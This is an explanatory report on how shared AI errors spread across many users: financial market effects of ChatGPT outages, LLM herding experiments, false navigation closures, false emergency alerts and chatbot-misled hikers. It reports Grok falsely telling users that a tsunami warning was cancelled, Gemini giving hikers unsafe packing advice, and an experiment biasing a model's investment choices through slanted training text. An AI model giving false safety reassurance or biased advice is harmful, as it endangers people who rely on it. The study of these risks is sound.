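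People who use the same chatbot don't all see the same wording, because they phrase questions differently, add details about themselves and write in different languages. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) reports that prompts in several languages produced more varied answers from the same model. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found more variety when a model reasoned in a language other than English, though it still gave its final answers in English. Personalisation might also preserve variety. In the theoretical model of *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a shared system can make everyone write alike, but personalised systems can preserve differences in style.

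A chatbot's answers can vary and still share the same mistake. For example, it could tell a thousand people that a failing bank is safe, in different words each time. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, 30 answers from the same model were typically equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.3 independent answers. Some runs of the same model used different prompts, but differences between runs accounted for at most 11% of the variation in errors.

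When Kohli reworded the instructions, the nine models were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. The test shows that different models still share errors when the prompt changes. But all nine received the same new wording each time, so it doesn't show whether one model would make the same error for two users who phrase a question differently.

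Context probably protects people more when it changes the question. Someone with a rash and someone with chest pain need different answers, so a mistake about rashes misleads only one of them. Even people with the same rash will mostly ask on different days. A mistake misleads many people at once only when they want the same fact at about the same time, as they might during a flood, an election or a bank run. Their circumstances differ less at such times, and the system may have little reliable information.

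### When errors feed back into AI

Shared errors could also build up over time. People repeat what a chatbot told them, developers train the next model on what people wrote, and that model passes the error on. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, represent this loop with two equations, one for the average error in what the public believes and one for the error in AI output:

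next public error = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α × public error + (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ) × AI error

next AI error = (1 − γ) × public error + γ × AI error

Here α measures how much errors grow as people pass them on, and μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI. People correct or forget a share δ of errors each period, and a filter removes a share κ of AI error before it reaches them. The weight that AI training gives to older data is γ.

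The loop is stable, meaning that errors die out, if

(1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

If the left-hand side is above 1, even small errors keep growing. The condition doesn't include the weight on older data, so giving recent data less weight in retraining can change how fast errors grow or shrink but can't make an unstable loop stable.

Under Bos and Bosi's condition, a society that is stable without AI stays stable however much AI it uses, even without a filter. They present the result as a reason to filter AI output more strictly as people rely on it more, but their condition gives less cause for alarm. If α is 1.05 and people correct 10% of errors, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 1.05, or about 0.95, without AI, so errors die out. It falls to about 0.93 if people get 30% of their information from unfiltered AI. If α is 1.2, society is unstable without AI (1.08) and becomes stable when half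 its information comes from AI (0.99).

This reassuring result follows from the model's assumption, which may be wrong, that errors grow when people take them from one another but not when they take them directly from AI. The basic equations also hold α and δ fixed, though AI might change both. If reliance on AI made people correct only 2% of errors instead of 10%, the left-hand side in the example with 30% AI use would rise from 0.93 to 1.01, and errors would slowly grow.

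The model contains no data, and its equations are approximations that hold only while beliefs are close to the truth. They can show when small errors would start to grow, but not how large they would become. Spiro's results are weak evidence about both halves of the loop. The AI models' errors resemble those people made before ChatGPT, which suggests that errors pass from people to AI. The test on Metaculus found no clear sign that errors pass from AI back to people.

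## Do shared AI signals destabilise financial markets?

Shared AI advice may make share prices slightly more volatile. The most direct evidence, a study of ChatGPT outages, has some serious weaknesses and found effects far smaller than a crash. Other researchers have found that AI helps small investors trade on better information.

### Why shared mistakes move prices

Most mistakes by small investors hardly affect anyone else. Suppose 10,000 people each trade 100 shares of a company for no good reason, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. They trade a million shares in total, but the purchases and sales nearly cancel out, typically leaving a gap of about 10,000 shares. If 1,000 of those people instead all sell because the same chatbot misread a piece of news, the gap grows to about 100,000 shares.

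The buyer of those extra shares is often a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day and earns the spread, the small difference between its buying and selling prices. If sellers keep arriving, the market maker lowers its price and may widen the spread, because it risks holding shares that are losing value. The shared mistake then changes the price everyone else gets.

Professional traders can profit by buying shares that have become too cheap, which limits the damage, but they may hold back if they fear the price will fall further before it recovers. Lee, Shleifer and Thaler argued in 1991 that shared mistakes are also harder to escape when they affect many companies at once. Someone who owns shares in 50 companies can mostly ignore unrelated mistakes about each of them, but has little protection if the mistakes all push prices the same way.

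### What happened when ChatGPT went down

If ChatGPT leads many investors to make the same trades, their trades should become less alike when it stops working. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses this idea to study 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. The outages lasted from 16 minutes to a full trading day, with an average of about 100 minutes. The paper identifies the causes of 11 of them, such as software bugs and a power failure at a data centre, and none of these causes was related to the markets.

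The study covers 2,340 US stocks. For each one, it compares every five-minute period of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, which accounts for differences between companies and times of day. Trading records don't include the names of buyers and sellers, so the study uses a standard method that identifies small investors' trades by the fractions of a cent in their prices.

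| Measure | Change while ChatGPT was down |
|---|---|
| Shares traded by small investors | −5.6% |
| Number of trades by small investors | −6.3% |
| How far a trade moves the price | −15% |
| Spread that market makers quote | −2.5% |
| Spread that traders actually pay | −4.4% |
| Price swings within five minutes | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
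| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

The drop in trading suggests that some small investors were using ChatGPT to decide what to do. Trading also became slightly cheaper. Someone who bought $1,000 of shares and later sold them would typically have paid about 90 cents in spreads, and about 4 cents less during an outage.

Share prices also moved together less during outages. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern in five-minute price changes explained 14.1% of the variation, down from 20.8% normally. Across the whole market, the figure fell from 17.0% to 11.4%. This is consistent with ChatGPT normally leading investors in many companies to trade in the same direction.

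Three measures of investor disagreement rose, which He's paper takes as evidence that ChatGPT makes opinions more alike. But these measures are indirect, because they are based on how heavy trading is compared with the rest of the market or with what price changes would predict. One can rise simply because trading in other companies fell.

A more direct test found no sign that ChatGPT makes trading more one-sided. If ChatGPT leads people to buy or sell the same shares together, small investors' trades should split more evenly between buying and selling when it is down. Instead, the split was slightly less even during outages, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

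The split did vary more from one five-minute period to the next, but by less than 2%. The paper interprets this as a loss of coordination, but a fall in the number of trades could also explain it, just as the share of heads varies more in sets of ten coin tosses than in sets of a thousand. If each trade were an independent coin toss, 6.3% fewer trades would make the split vary about 3% more, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

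### Overreaction or good information

People who trade alike may be right. If a chatbot correctly tells thousands of investors that a company is in trouble, they should sell, and the price should fall. To distinguish justified selling from overreaction, He examines what the price does next. It should stay down if the sellers knew something true and recover if they overreacted.

When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by small investors was followed by lower prices over the next 15 minutes but higher prices three to five days later. During outages, the quick fall disappeared and prices tended to be lower over the next few days, as if the sellers had been better informed without ChatGPT. The difference between outages and normal times was smaller for companies with a lot of recent news, which makes sense if a chatbot's answers are most alike when it has little information.

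However, the main differences between outages and normal times in this test are significant only at the 10% level. If ChatGPT had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large up to one time in ten. The recovery also appears after selling but not after buying. The paper's explanation is that people can usually sell only what they already own, so they may think harder about what to sell than about what to buy.

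One of the results for buying points the other way, suggesting that ChatGPT helped people buy better shares. Small investors' purchases during outages did worse over the next three days than their purchases when ChatGPT was available. The paper's text says that outages made no significant difference to buying, but this result is statistically stronger than any of the main ones for selling. However, it appears at only one of the seven time horizons, so it may well be chance.

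### Reasons to doubt the outage results

The comparison days may make the outages look calmer than they were. One outage began at 2 p.m. on 26 December 2024, in a quiet holiday week. Its comparison days include 18 December, when US shares fell by about 3% after a Federal Reserve announcement, also at 2 p.m. Another outage, on 20 March 2023, is compared with days from the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Prices swing more and move together more after events like these, whether or not anyone is using ChatGPT.

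Those two outages make up 15% of the total outage time. Most of his results held when he removed outages that coincided with major economic announcements, but he kept these two in. It would be worth repeating the analysis without them to see how much they affect the results.

The fall of 27.5% in market-wide volatility also seems too large. A 6% drop in small investors' trading seems unlikely to calm the whole market that much, since professionals do much of the trading in the largest companies. The estimate is also less precise than one would expect from the study's 1.6 million observations. Market-wide volatility is the same for every company at a given moment, so the estimate effectively depends on 21 outages and roughly a hundred comparison days.

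The paper acknowledges several other limits. It covers only ChatGPT, and it has no record of what people asked or what ChatGPT told them. It has no data on individual accounts, so it can't show that the people who traded differently were ChatGPT users. Some ChatGPT users may have switched to another chatbot during the outages, in which case the study would understate the effect of AI in general. It also leaves out companies whose shares attract few small investors.

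The results may also be out of date, because 15 of the 21 outages happened in 2023, when ChatGPT was new. More investors probably use chatbots now. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* cites surveys in which over 40% of small investors report using AI for investment decisions, but the headline of one, from the trading platform eToro, also covers people who are only open to using it.

### Calmer without the signals

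If the results are right, they support the worry about synchronised error but count against the worry that people can't cope when the guidance stops. Some investors presumably wanted advice during the outages, and a few may have lost money while they waited for it, but the market as a whole became calmer and slightly cheaper to trade in.

He's paper suggests a reason. Small investors normally trade slightly against overnight price moves, buying what has fallen and selling what has risen. This helps other traders by providing buyers when many people want to sell. During ChatGPT outages, the tendency became more than five times as strong. ChatGPT may weaken it by drawing everyone's attention to the same news.

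But an outage of an hour or two is a mild test, because most people can put off buying shares for that long. Someone who has borrowed money to invest and sees prices plunging may not be able to wait, and might sell everything to be safe if no advice is available.

### Evidence that AI helps investors

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) also studied ChatGPT outages but reached a more favourable conclusion about AI-assisted trading. According to summaries in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* and other papers, they found that small investors made fewer well-informed trades during outages, and that AI-assisted trading made prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. Both studies find that people trade less without ChatGPT, but they differ on whether the missing trades were good ones.

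He also cites fairly favourable evidence from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. In a study by Even-Tov and colleagues, the ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, without affecting their risk-adjusted returns. ChatGPT may therefore have been helping people spread their money more widely rather than pushing them all into the same shares.

*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects may depend on where people use AI. The researchers studied posts about US companies on two websites from June 2022 to December 2024, and used software to estimate which ones AI had written. The software was 98% accurate on a test set the researchers built.

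One of the sites, Seeking Alpha, pays its authors, and its editors review every article before publication. Its authors used AI more when information was scarce or the company was unfamiliar to them. After very optimistic AI-written articles, the company's share price rose about 0.35% over the next week, with no sign of a later reversal. Readers' comments also became about 10% less divided, and spreads narrowed.

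The other site, WallStreetBets, is a Reddit forum where nobody reviews posts in advance. AI use there was 44–55% higher after heavy buying by small investors. The mood of AI-written posts also spread to the comments below them, and trading volume and volatility rose over the next five days. The odds of an extreme jump in the share price, which attracts people who treat shares like lottery tickets, rose by 44% over the following week.

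These are associations, and on WallStreetBets the cause could easily run the other way. If people use AI to write about shares that are already exciting, AI-written posts will precede large price swings even if nobody acts on them. Seeking Alpha's readers are also richer and more experienced, so its editors may not fully explain the difference between the two sites.

Still, the Seeking Alpha results make it harder to treat agreement among investors as a bad sign. AI articles there were also associated with less disagreement, but prices seem to have become more accurate. Less disagreement is worrying only if investors agree on something false, so the reversal test matters more than the measures of disagreement in the outage study.

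### Whether AI models follow the crowd

Investors can also make the same mistake together by herding, which AI might reduce. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment on professional traders, using language models instead. In its simpler version, each trader decides whether to buy or sell an asset that will turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Traders get a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and they can see what earlier traders did. A trader who herds ignores the hint and does what most of the others have done.

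In this version, following the hint is always best. The professionals consistently followed their hints in 46% of their decisions and herded in 5%. The AI traders, averaged over four models, did so in 61% and never herded. In a harder version, the traders knew that the asset's value might not have changed. The professionals consistently followed their hints in 51% of these decisions and herded in 6%, while the AI traders followed theirs consistently in 97% and herded in 0%.

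The AI traders' independence was partly a mistake. In the harder version, earlier trades sometimes reveal so much that a trader should ignore the hint. In one round, four of the six previous traders had bought and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only the hint, so it valued the asset at 70 if the hint was good and 30 if it was bad. Given what the earlier trades revealed, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was right either way. When the researchers guided the models towards the most profitable decisions, the models herded 47% of the time.

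This is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will prevent bubbles. People will probably ask their trading tools to make as much money as possible, and tools that do this well may follow the crowd. The low rates of herding in the main experiment may therefore not last. Herding isn't always harmful, though, because herding for good reasons can help prices reflect what traders know.

Hansen and Lee's results are even less reassuring about synchronised error. Each simulated trader had a separate hint, so traders who followed their hints still made independent decisions. Real investors who ask one chatbot about the same news may all get the same hint. In the harder version, three of the four models followed their hints every time. If all the traders had received the same wrong hint, those models would have made the same wrong trade, whereas the professionals would have been less predictable.

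Colour also affected the models' decisions, as it does people's. With green for good news and red for bad, the models made no outright errors, such as buying on bad news. When the researchers swapped the colours, 25% of decisions were outright errors. These models are now old, and newer ones may handle the colours better, but a fault like this in a popular trading tool would affect all its users at once.

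### Advice that changes for no good reason

Another experiment shows how something irrelevant can change a model's investment advice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) gave eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, a repeated choice between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3, while the stock either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the model had to learn from the results which kind it was facing.

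On average, a good stock earns $5 and a bad one loses $5. To make the most money, a model should choose the stock only when it estimates a more than 80% chance that the stock is good. Before each choice, the model received an unrelated picture, such as a smiling basketball star or a losing team, and described what it associated with the picture.

Replacing negative pictures with positive ones made the models choose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often. It barely changed their estimates of the chance that the stock was good, which stayed close to the mathematically correct figures. Someone who checked only those estimates would therefore have missed the problem. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models, which suggests that it may shrink as models improve.

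Pictures like these probably wouldn't move a market, because different users show a chatbot different things and the effects would tend to cancel out. Zheng points out that the danger comes from influences that many users share, such as the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot, the pages the chatbot searches or the text it learns from.

In the same paper, Zheng also trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on cheerful made-up financial news and another on gloomy made-up financial news. The copy trained on cheerful news chose the stock 59% of the time, and the copy trained on gloomy news chose it 34% of the time. Training on restaurant reviews had a similar but smaller effect, with 51% for positive reviews and 42% for negative ones. A company that updated a popular chatbot with unusually upbeat text on any subject might therefore unintentionally make it favour risky investments more for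 all its users.

The outputs of models with different training varied most for vague headlines and least for headlines with precise numbers. This fits the outage study, where signs of overreaction were weaker for companies with more news.

The experiment involved no human investors, so it can't show how many people would follow the distorted advice. It also tested a much simpler choice than most investors face. Real investors would have several sources of information, and a chatbot's excessive optimism might make them buy a little more of something they already wanted.

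### Regulators' concerns and the missing crisis

Regulators have warned about shared AI signals for several years. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2024), an international body of financial authorities, listed correlated markets among the weaknesses that AI could make worse, along with cyber attacks and dependence on the same outside suppliers. According to Hansen and Lee, the International Monetary Fund's 2024 stability report made herding one of the most cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. The outage study cites a similar concern from the Bank of England in 2025.

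Authorities' ability to detect the problem has lagged. The FSB returned to the subject in October 2025 with a report on how authorities could monitor AI. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption*, many authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring, and it had gaps in areas including correlated markets.

More recent warnings have emphasised other dangers. Andrew Bailey warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (August 2026) that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall and that the most advanced AI models posed risks. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) describes the AI part of the letter as a warning about cybersecurity. The letter is only two pages long, so it doesn't show that the FSB has stopped worrying about correlated trading.

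InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that regulators were also concerned about high share prices and growing borrowing by small investors. Borrowing could make a modest shared mistake cause serious damage. If someone invests $10,000 of their own money and $10,000 of borrowed money, a 10% fall in prices costs them 20% of their own money, and the lender may force them to sell. Enough forced sales would push prices down further and force other borrowers to sell, including people who never asked a chatbot for advice.

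*FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FSB published 12 recommended practices for using AI responsibly. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026), a presentation given during the consultation, described them as a reference for financial institutions, mainly their boards and senior managers, rather than an international standard. The practices may help banks and brokers that build AI into their own services, but they have little bearing on someone at home who asks ChatGPT which shares to sell.

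Nobody appears to have traced a market crisis to shared AI advice. In June 2026, Hansen and Lee said that AI adoption was still early and that its effects on whole markets had not yet appeared. The harms in the outage study are slightly higher trading costs and more volatile prices, which an ordinary investor might never notice.

That is only moderately reassuring, because such a crisis would be hard to identify. Investigators would need to know what a chatbot told people and what those people then traded. AI companies have the chat records and brokers have the trading records, but the outage study had neither. It would also be easy to blame AI wrongly. Investors created the dot-com bubble without chatbots, and in 2021 WallStreetBets users helped drive GameStop's share price up sharply by encouraging one another to buy. If a similar bubble formed today, many buyers would probably have consulted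 a chatbot, but that alone wouldn't show that its advice had caused the bubble.

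## What happens when many people get the same wrong directions or warnings?

A wrong signal that many people follow can change share prices or journey times for everyone. Navigation apps have sent large numbers of drivers away from open motorways, and emergency systems have sent false warnings to millions of phones. Most of the reported harm has been congestion, delay and fear, and it has usually ended within hours.

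### A road that seems closed

Suppose 1,000 drivers are heading for the same town. The main road takes 10 + *x*/50 minutes and a side road takes 15 + *x*/25 minutes, where *x* is the number of cars on that road. The drivers settle at 750 on the main road and 250 on the side road, because both routes then take 25 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

If a navigation app wrongly shows the main road as closed and everyone takes the side road, the journey takes 15 + 1,000/25 = 55 minutes. Each driver loses half an hour, including the 250 who would have taken the side road anyway. Some of those 250 may not use the app.

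The loss depends heavily on how many of the 750 main-road drivers believe the notice:

| Main-road drivers who divert | Time on main road | Time on side road | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 20% | 22 min | 31 min | 25.6 min |
| 50% | 17.5 min | 40 min | 31.6 min |
| All | 10 min (empty) | 55 min | 55 min |

If a fifth of drivers divert because of a false notice, the average journey takes only 36 seconds longer, because the drivers who stay on the main road have a faster trip. If all drivers divert instead of half, the number following the false notice doubles, but the total time lost more than quadruples. The same notice would therefore do far more damage in an app that everyone uses than in one that a fifth of drivers use.

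In the example, a driver who ignores the notice when everyone else has diverted arrives in about 10 minutes instead of 55. A quick check can therefore save drivers a lot of time if they think to make one, which can limit how many follow the notice. However, real queues can grow much faster than these simple formulas predict.

### False closures on real motorways

Google Maps showed false road closures across Germany on 29 May 2025, when roads were already busy at the start of the Ascension Day holiday. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025) reports that drivers looking for other routes caused jams and that confused people contacted the police. Some drivers got stuck on narrow country roads, and a few feared a terrorist attack or hacking, according to Brussels Signal's *If Germans invaded Belgium again would they use Google Maps* (2025).

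The false closures had disappeared by early evening. Drivers who opened Apple Maps or Waze in the meantime saw normal traffic. Google also owns Waze, so two products from the same company don't always fail together.

It is unclear whether AI contributed to the fault. Google Maps combines data from outside companies, public transport authorities and users' reports, and a mistake could have come from any of these. Google said at the time that it was investigating.

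For more than half a day on 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed. The City of Wiesbaden said in a press release, *False Report Circulated for Hours*, that many drivers left the motorway and that the effect on city traffic was particularly severe in the rush hour. The city didn't estimate how many drivers diverted or how much time people lost.

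In Italy, Google Maps advised drivers to leave the Brenner motorway between Bolzano and Trento although it was fully open. 9Colonne's *Phantom closure on the Brenner highway, yet another Google Maps error* reports that roadworks had narrowed the carriageway there, which may have caused the error. Google Maps had also shown a false closure further north on the same motorway the previous spring.

These are fairly clear cases of synchronised error, but they only disrupted traffic temporarily. Congestion would be more dangerous if it trapped ambulances or people trying to escape a fire.

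### Chatbots that cancelled a tsunami warning

After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast on 29 July 2025, authorities warned Hawaii to expect a tsunami. Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X, repeatedly said that the warning had been cancelled. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok claimed the cancellation came at 3.23 p.m. and Hawaii was safe. But the authorities had issued the warning at 2.43 p.m. and kept it in force until after 10.30 p.m., and the waves arrived in the evening.

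Four minutes after the supposed cancellation, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. This inconsistency is worrying because users couldn't know which answer to believe, but it also meant that they did not all make the same mistake.

People reported similar errors in Google's AI summaries. At least one critic had made the summary appear by adding "+ai" to the search, so it is unclear how many people would have seen it without doing that. Google said that its search results update quickly and that it was now showing a dedicated alert for the tsunami.

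Nobody knows how many people believed the false answers, or whether anyone stayed near the water because of them. The danger passed without major damage, partly by luck, so the incident is weak evidence of what would happen in a worse tsunami.

False reassurance can be deadly even if very few people believe it. Suppose 50,000 people need to leave a stretch of coast before a tsunami, and 1% stay because they believe a chatbot's false claim that the warning is over. Those 500 people would be in the path of the wave, even though the evacuation would look like a success, with clear roads and 99% of people safe. By contrast, a false road closure notice would hardly affect traffic if only 1% of drivers believed it.

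### Alarms with no danger behind them

The largest false warnings in recent years came from ordinary software, faulty sensors and human error. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, an evacuation warning meant for people near one fire went to nearly 10 million people across the county. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), the map of the evacuation area failed to reach the federal alert system, probably because of a network fault. The software, made by Genasys, didn't alert the county that the map was missing.

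The message was also vague about the location, so people far from the fire couldn't easily tell it wasn't meant for them. The county cancelled it within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected version 20 minutes later. A second mistaken message went out the next day, according to the Long Beach Post (2025).

Late warnings were probably the more serious failure in those fires. According to the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025), an outside review found that a lack of resources and outdated policies delayed evacuation warnings as flames reached neighbourhoods. Two of the fires killed more than 30 people. Some of them might have died even with an earlier warning, but a message that briefly frightens people is a much smaller problem than one that comes too late.

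Another false alarm reached people in California and Nevada on 4 December 2025. ShakeAlert, an automated system that detects earthquakes, warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. According to a letter from the Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin (2025), the alert reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area. The US Geological Survey, which runs ShakeAlert, removed it quickly, but the alert still confused the public and emergency managers.

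USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five measuring stations. A communications fault caused false readings at three of them, the instrument at a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise. The software's safeguards did not catch these errors. Because three stations shared a fault, the five provided at most three independent sources, which is weaker evidence of an earthquake than the number of stations suggested.

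Google runs a system that uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes. In February 2025, it sent two alerts to people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro about earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Brazil's official seismic network had detected nothing, although its instruments can pick up tremors below magnitude 2, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). Google apologised and temporarily switched the system off in Brazil, according to PhoneArena's *Google's early warning system fail causes its deactivation in an entire country*.

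The same system made the opposite mistake during the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. It sent 500,000 low-level notifications when it could have sent 10 million urgent ones, according to Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025). Such errors are hard to avoid because waiting for more data makes the estimate more accurate but leaves people less time to take cover, as Google's Stogaitis explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* (2025). A system that never gave a false alarm would probably miss or delay some real ones.

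### A fake picture that stopped the trains

After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. The picture was probably AI-generated, and the bridge was fine. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains from crossing it for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the closure delayed 32 passenger and freight trains.

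The picture disrupted the journeys of everyone on board by worrying the one organisation that controlled the trains, whereas the false road closures had to fool thousands of people.

Network Rail was probably right to stop the trains, since an hour and a half of delays does far less harm than an accident on a broken bridge. A UK transport minister told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report from the public (Hendy, 2025, *Railways*). It responds to such reports by inspecting the site while checking drivers' reports, cameras and structural sensors. That is sensible for one picture, but if somebody posted a new one every day, Network Rail would have to choose between constant delays and a growing risk of ignoring real damage.

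A fake video can also depict a real event. In February 2026, a bridge under construction in the Chinese province of Jiangsu collapsed, killing five people. The next day, somebody posted a video supposedly showing the collapse, and a local television station used parts of it in a news segment before deleting its post. Annie Lab's *False* (2026), a fact check, found that the video was probably AI-generated from a photo of the construction. The video misled viewers about how the collapse looked, but they were right to believe that the bridge had fallen.

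Beaty (2025) reports in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* that fake videos also spread during the Pacific tsunami alert, and that many got millions of views. Views are a poor measure of harm, because someone on the coast who believed a video of a giant wave might have correctly moved inland. Beaty is more concerned that people who know fakes exist may hesitate when they see real evidence of danger. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for how often it happens.

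### Whether people ignore the next warning

If one false warning made people ignore the next real one, even a harmless error could eventually lead to deaths. The best evidence on repeated false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, where no tornado follows about three-quarters of warnings. Studies disagree about how much these false alarms matter.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more. The study didn't observe what people did when they heard the warnings.

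In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of tornado warnings and found that those in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action. Their estimate implies that if 80% of people in one county would act, about 77% would do so in a similar county with a false-alarm rate 10 percentage points higher. The effect on taking shelter was stronger.

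But people didn't seem to know how many false alarms they had lived through. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a false-alarm rate above 50%. Their impressions of the rate didn't predict their behaviour either. This is odd if people stop responding because they have lost faith in the warnings, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

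In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no evidence that false tornado alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. In their four surveys of about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people protected themselves, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so. However, false-alarm rates in these counties averaged almost 90%, and about 30% of participants lived where no tornado had followed any of the warnings. With rates so high almost everywhere, an effect would be hard to detect.

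Frequent false alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive, but people tolerate a surprising number of them. They may be less tolerant of AI errors, because a warning about an earthquake that never happened is harder to excuse than a false tornado warning, which usually comes with a real storm. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed distinguished between a justified warning that came to nothing and an unjustified one.

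In Google's survey of people who received its earthquake alerts, 79% of those who felt no shaking still found the alert very helpful. This is encouraging, but the alerts may have been correct, since a real earthquake may have occurred too far away for them to feel. The results also come only from the 1.5 million people who chose to answer, while Google had sent 790 million alerts.

#### The Hawaii missile alert

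The most studied false alarm is the one Hawaii's emergency agency sent on 13 January 2018. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to seek shelter and said it was not a drill. No AI was involved. An employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*). Officials corrected the error on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

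Accounts of how people reacted to the Hawaii alert seem to conflict. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, analysed media interviews with 207 people who received the warning and found that 136 took protective action. University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports on a survey in which most people looked for more information instead of immediately seeking shelter. Much of the difference probably arises because Gissing and Avci counted calling or texting others as protective action. Only about 70 of their responses describe looking for shelter.

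Neither sample represents Hawaii as a whole. Journalists chose whom to interview, perhaps favouring the most dramatic stories, and the researchers recruited volunteers for the survey through social media and email (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019, *Death was not in the agenda for the day*). Still, many people in both groups checked the alert, some by looking at websites or television and others by listening for sirens.

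The false alarm reduced trust. Murthy and colleagues compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Doubts about whether to believe future alerts emerged as a theme only after the correction. According to the British Psychological Society, researchers who examined the tweets of almost 15,000 people also found signs of raised anxiety for days afterwards, particularly among those who had seemed least anxious before.

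But the loss of trust seems to have been fairly specific to missile warnings. People in the University of Georgia survey said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. Some people also became better prepared. *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 209 Oahu residents, in which those made most anxious by the event were more likely to make and practise an emergency plan afterwards. This was also a convenience sample, and people who answer a survey about preparedness may be unusually interested in it.

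Hawaii hasn't faced a real missile since the 2018 false alert, so nobody knows whether people there would now ignore a real warning. Trust mostly survived that alert, but it might not if false alerts came every month.

### Hikers who followed a chatbot

Wrong directions can also endanger people without causing wider disruption. In August 2026, three inexperienced hikers got lost on Mount Shasta in California and spent the night in a steep canyon, where one injured a knee. They told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini chatbot to plan the route and decide what to pack. According to *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (El-Bawab, 2026), Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed.

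The chatbot was probably only part of the problem, since the hikers reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended time to turn back, and came down in the dark. FOX LA's *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026) reports that all three returned safely.

In 2025, two hikers near Vancouver got stuck in spring snow in flat-soled trainers after planning their trip with ChatGPT and Google Maps, and rescuers brought them boots and ski poles (Landymore, *Wrong Trail*). People can also make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. The Narwhal reports that hikers in the same area needed rescuing after Google Maps estimated 5 hours and 13 minutes for a route that can take 8 to 14 hours.

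An app may give the same bad estimate to everyone who asks about a route. But those people set out on different days and many turn back in time, so a volunteer rescue team is unlikely to face dozens of lost groups at once.

### Why the damage stayed limited

The shortest errors did little damage partly because few people had time to act on them. In the road example, if another 1,000 drivers set out every hour, a false closure that lasts one hour delays them by a total of 500 hours, and one that lasts 12 hours delays them by 6,000. Wiesbaden's head of transport demanded that Google correct such errors within minutes.

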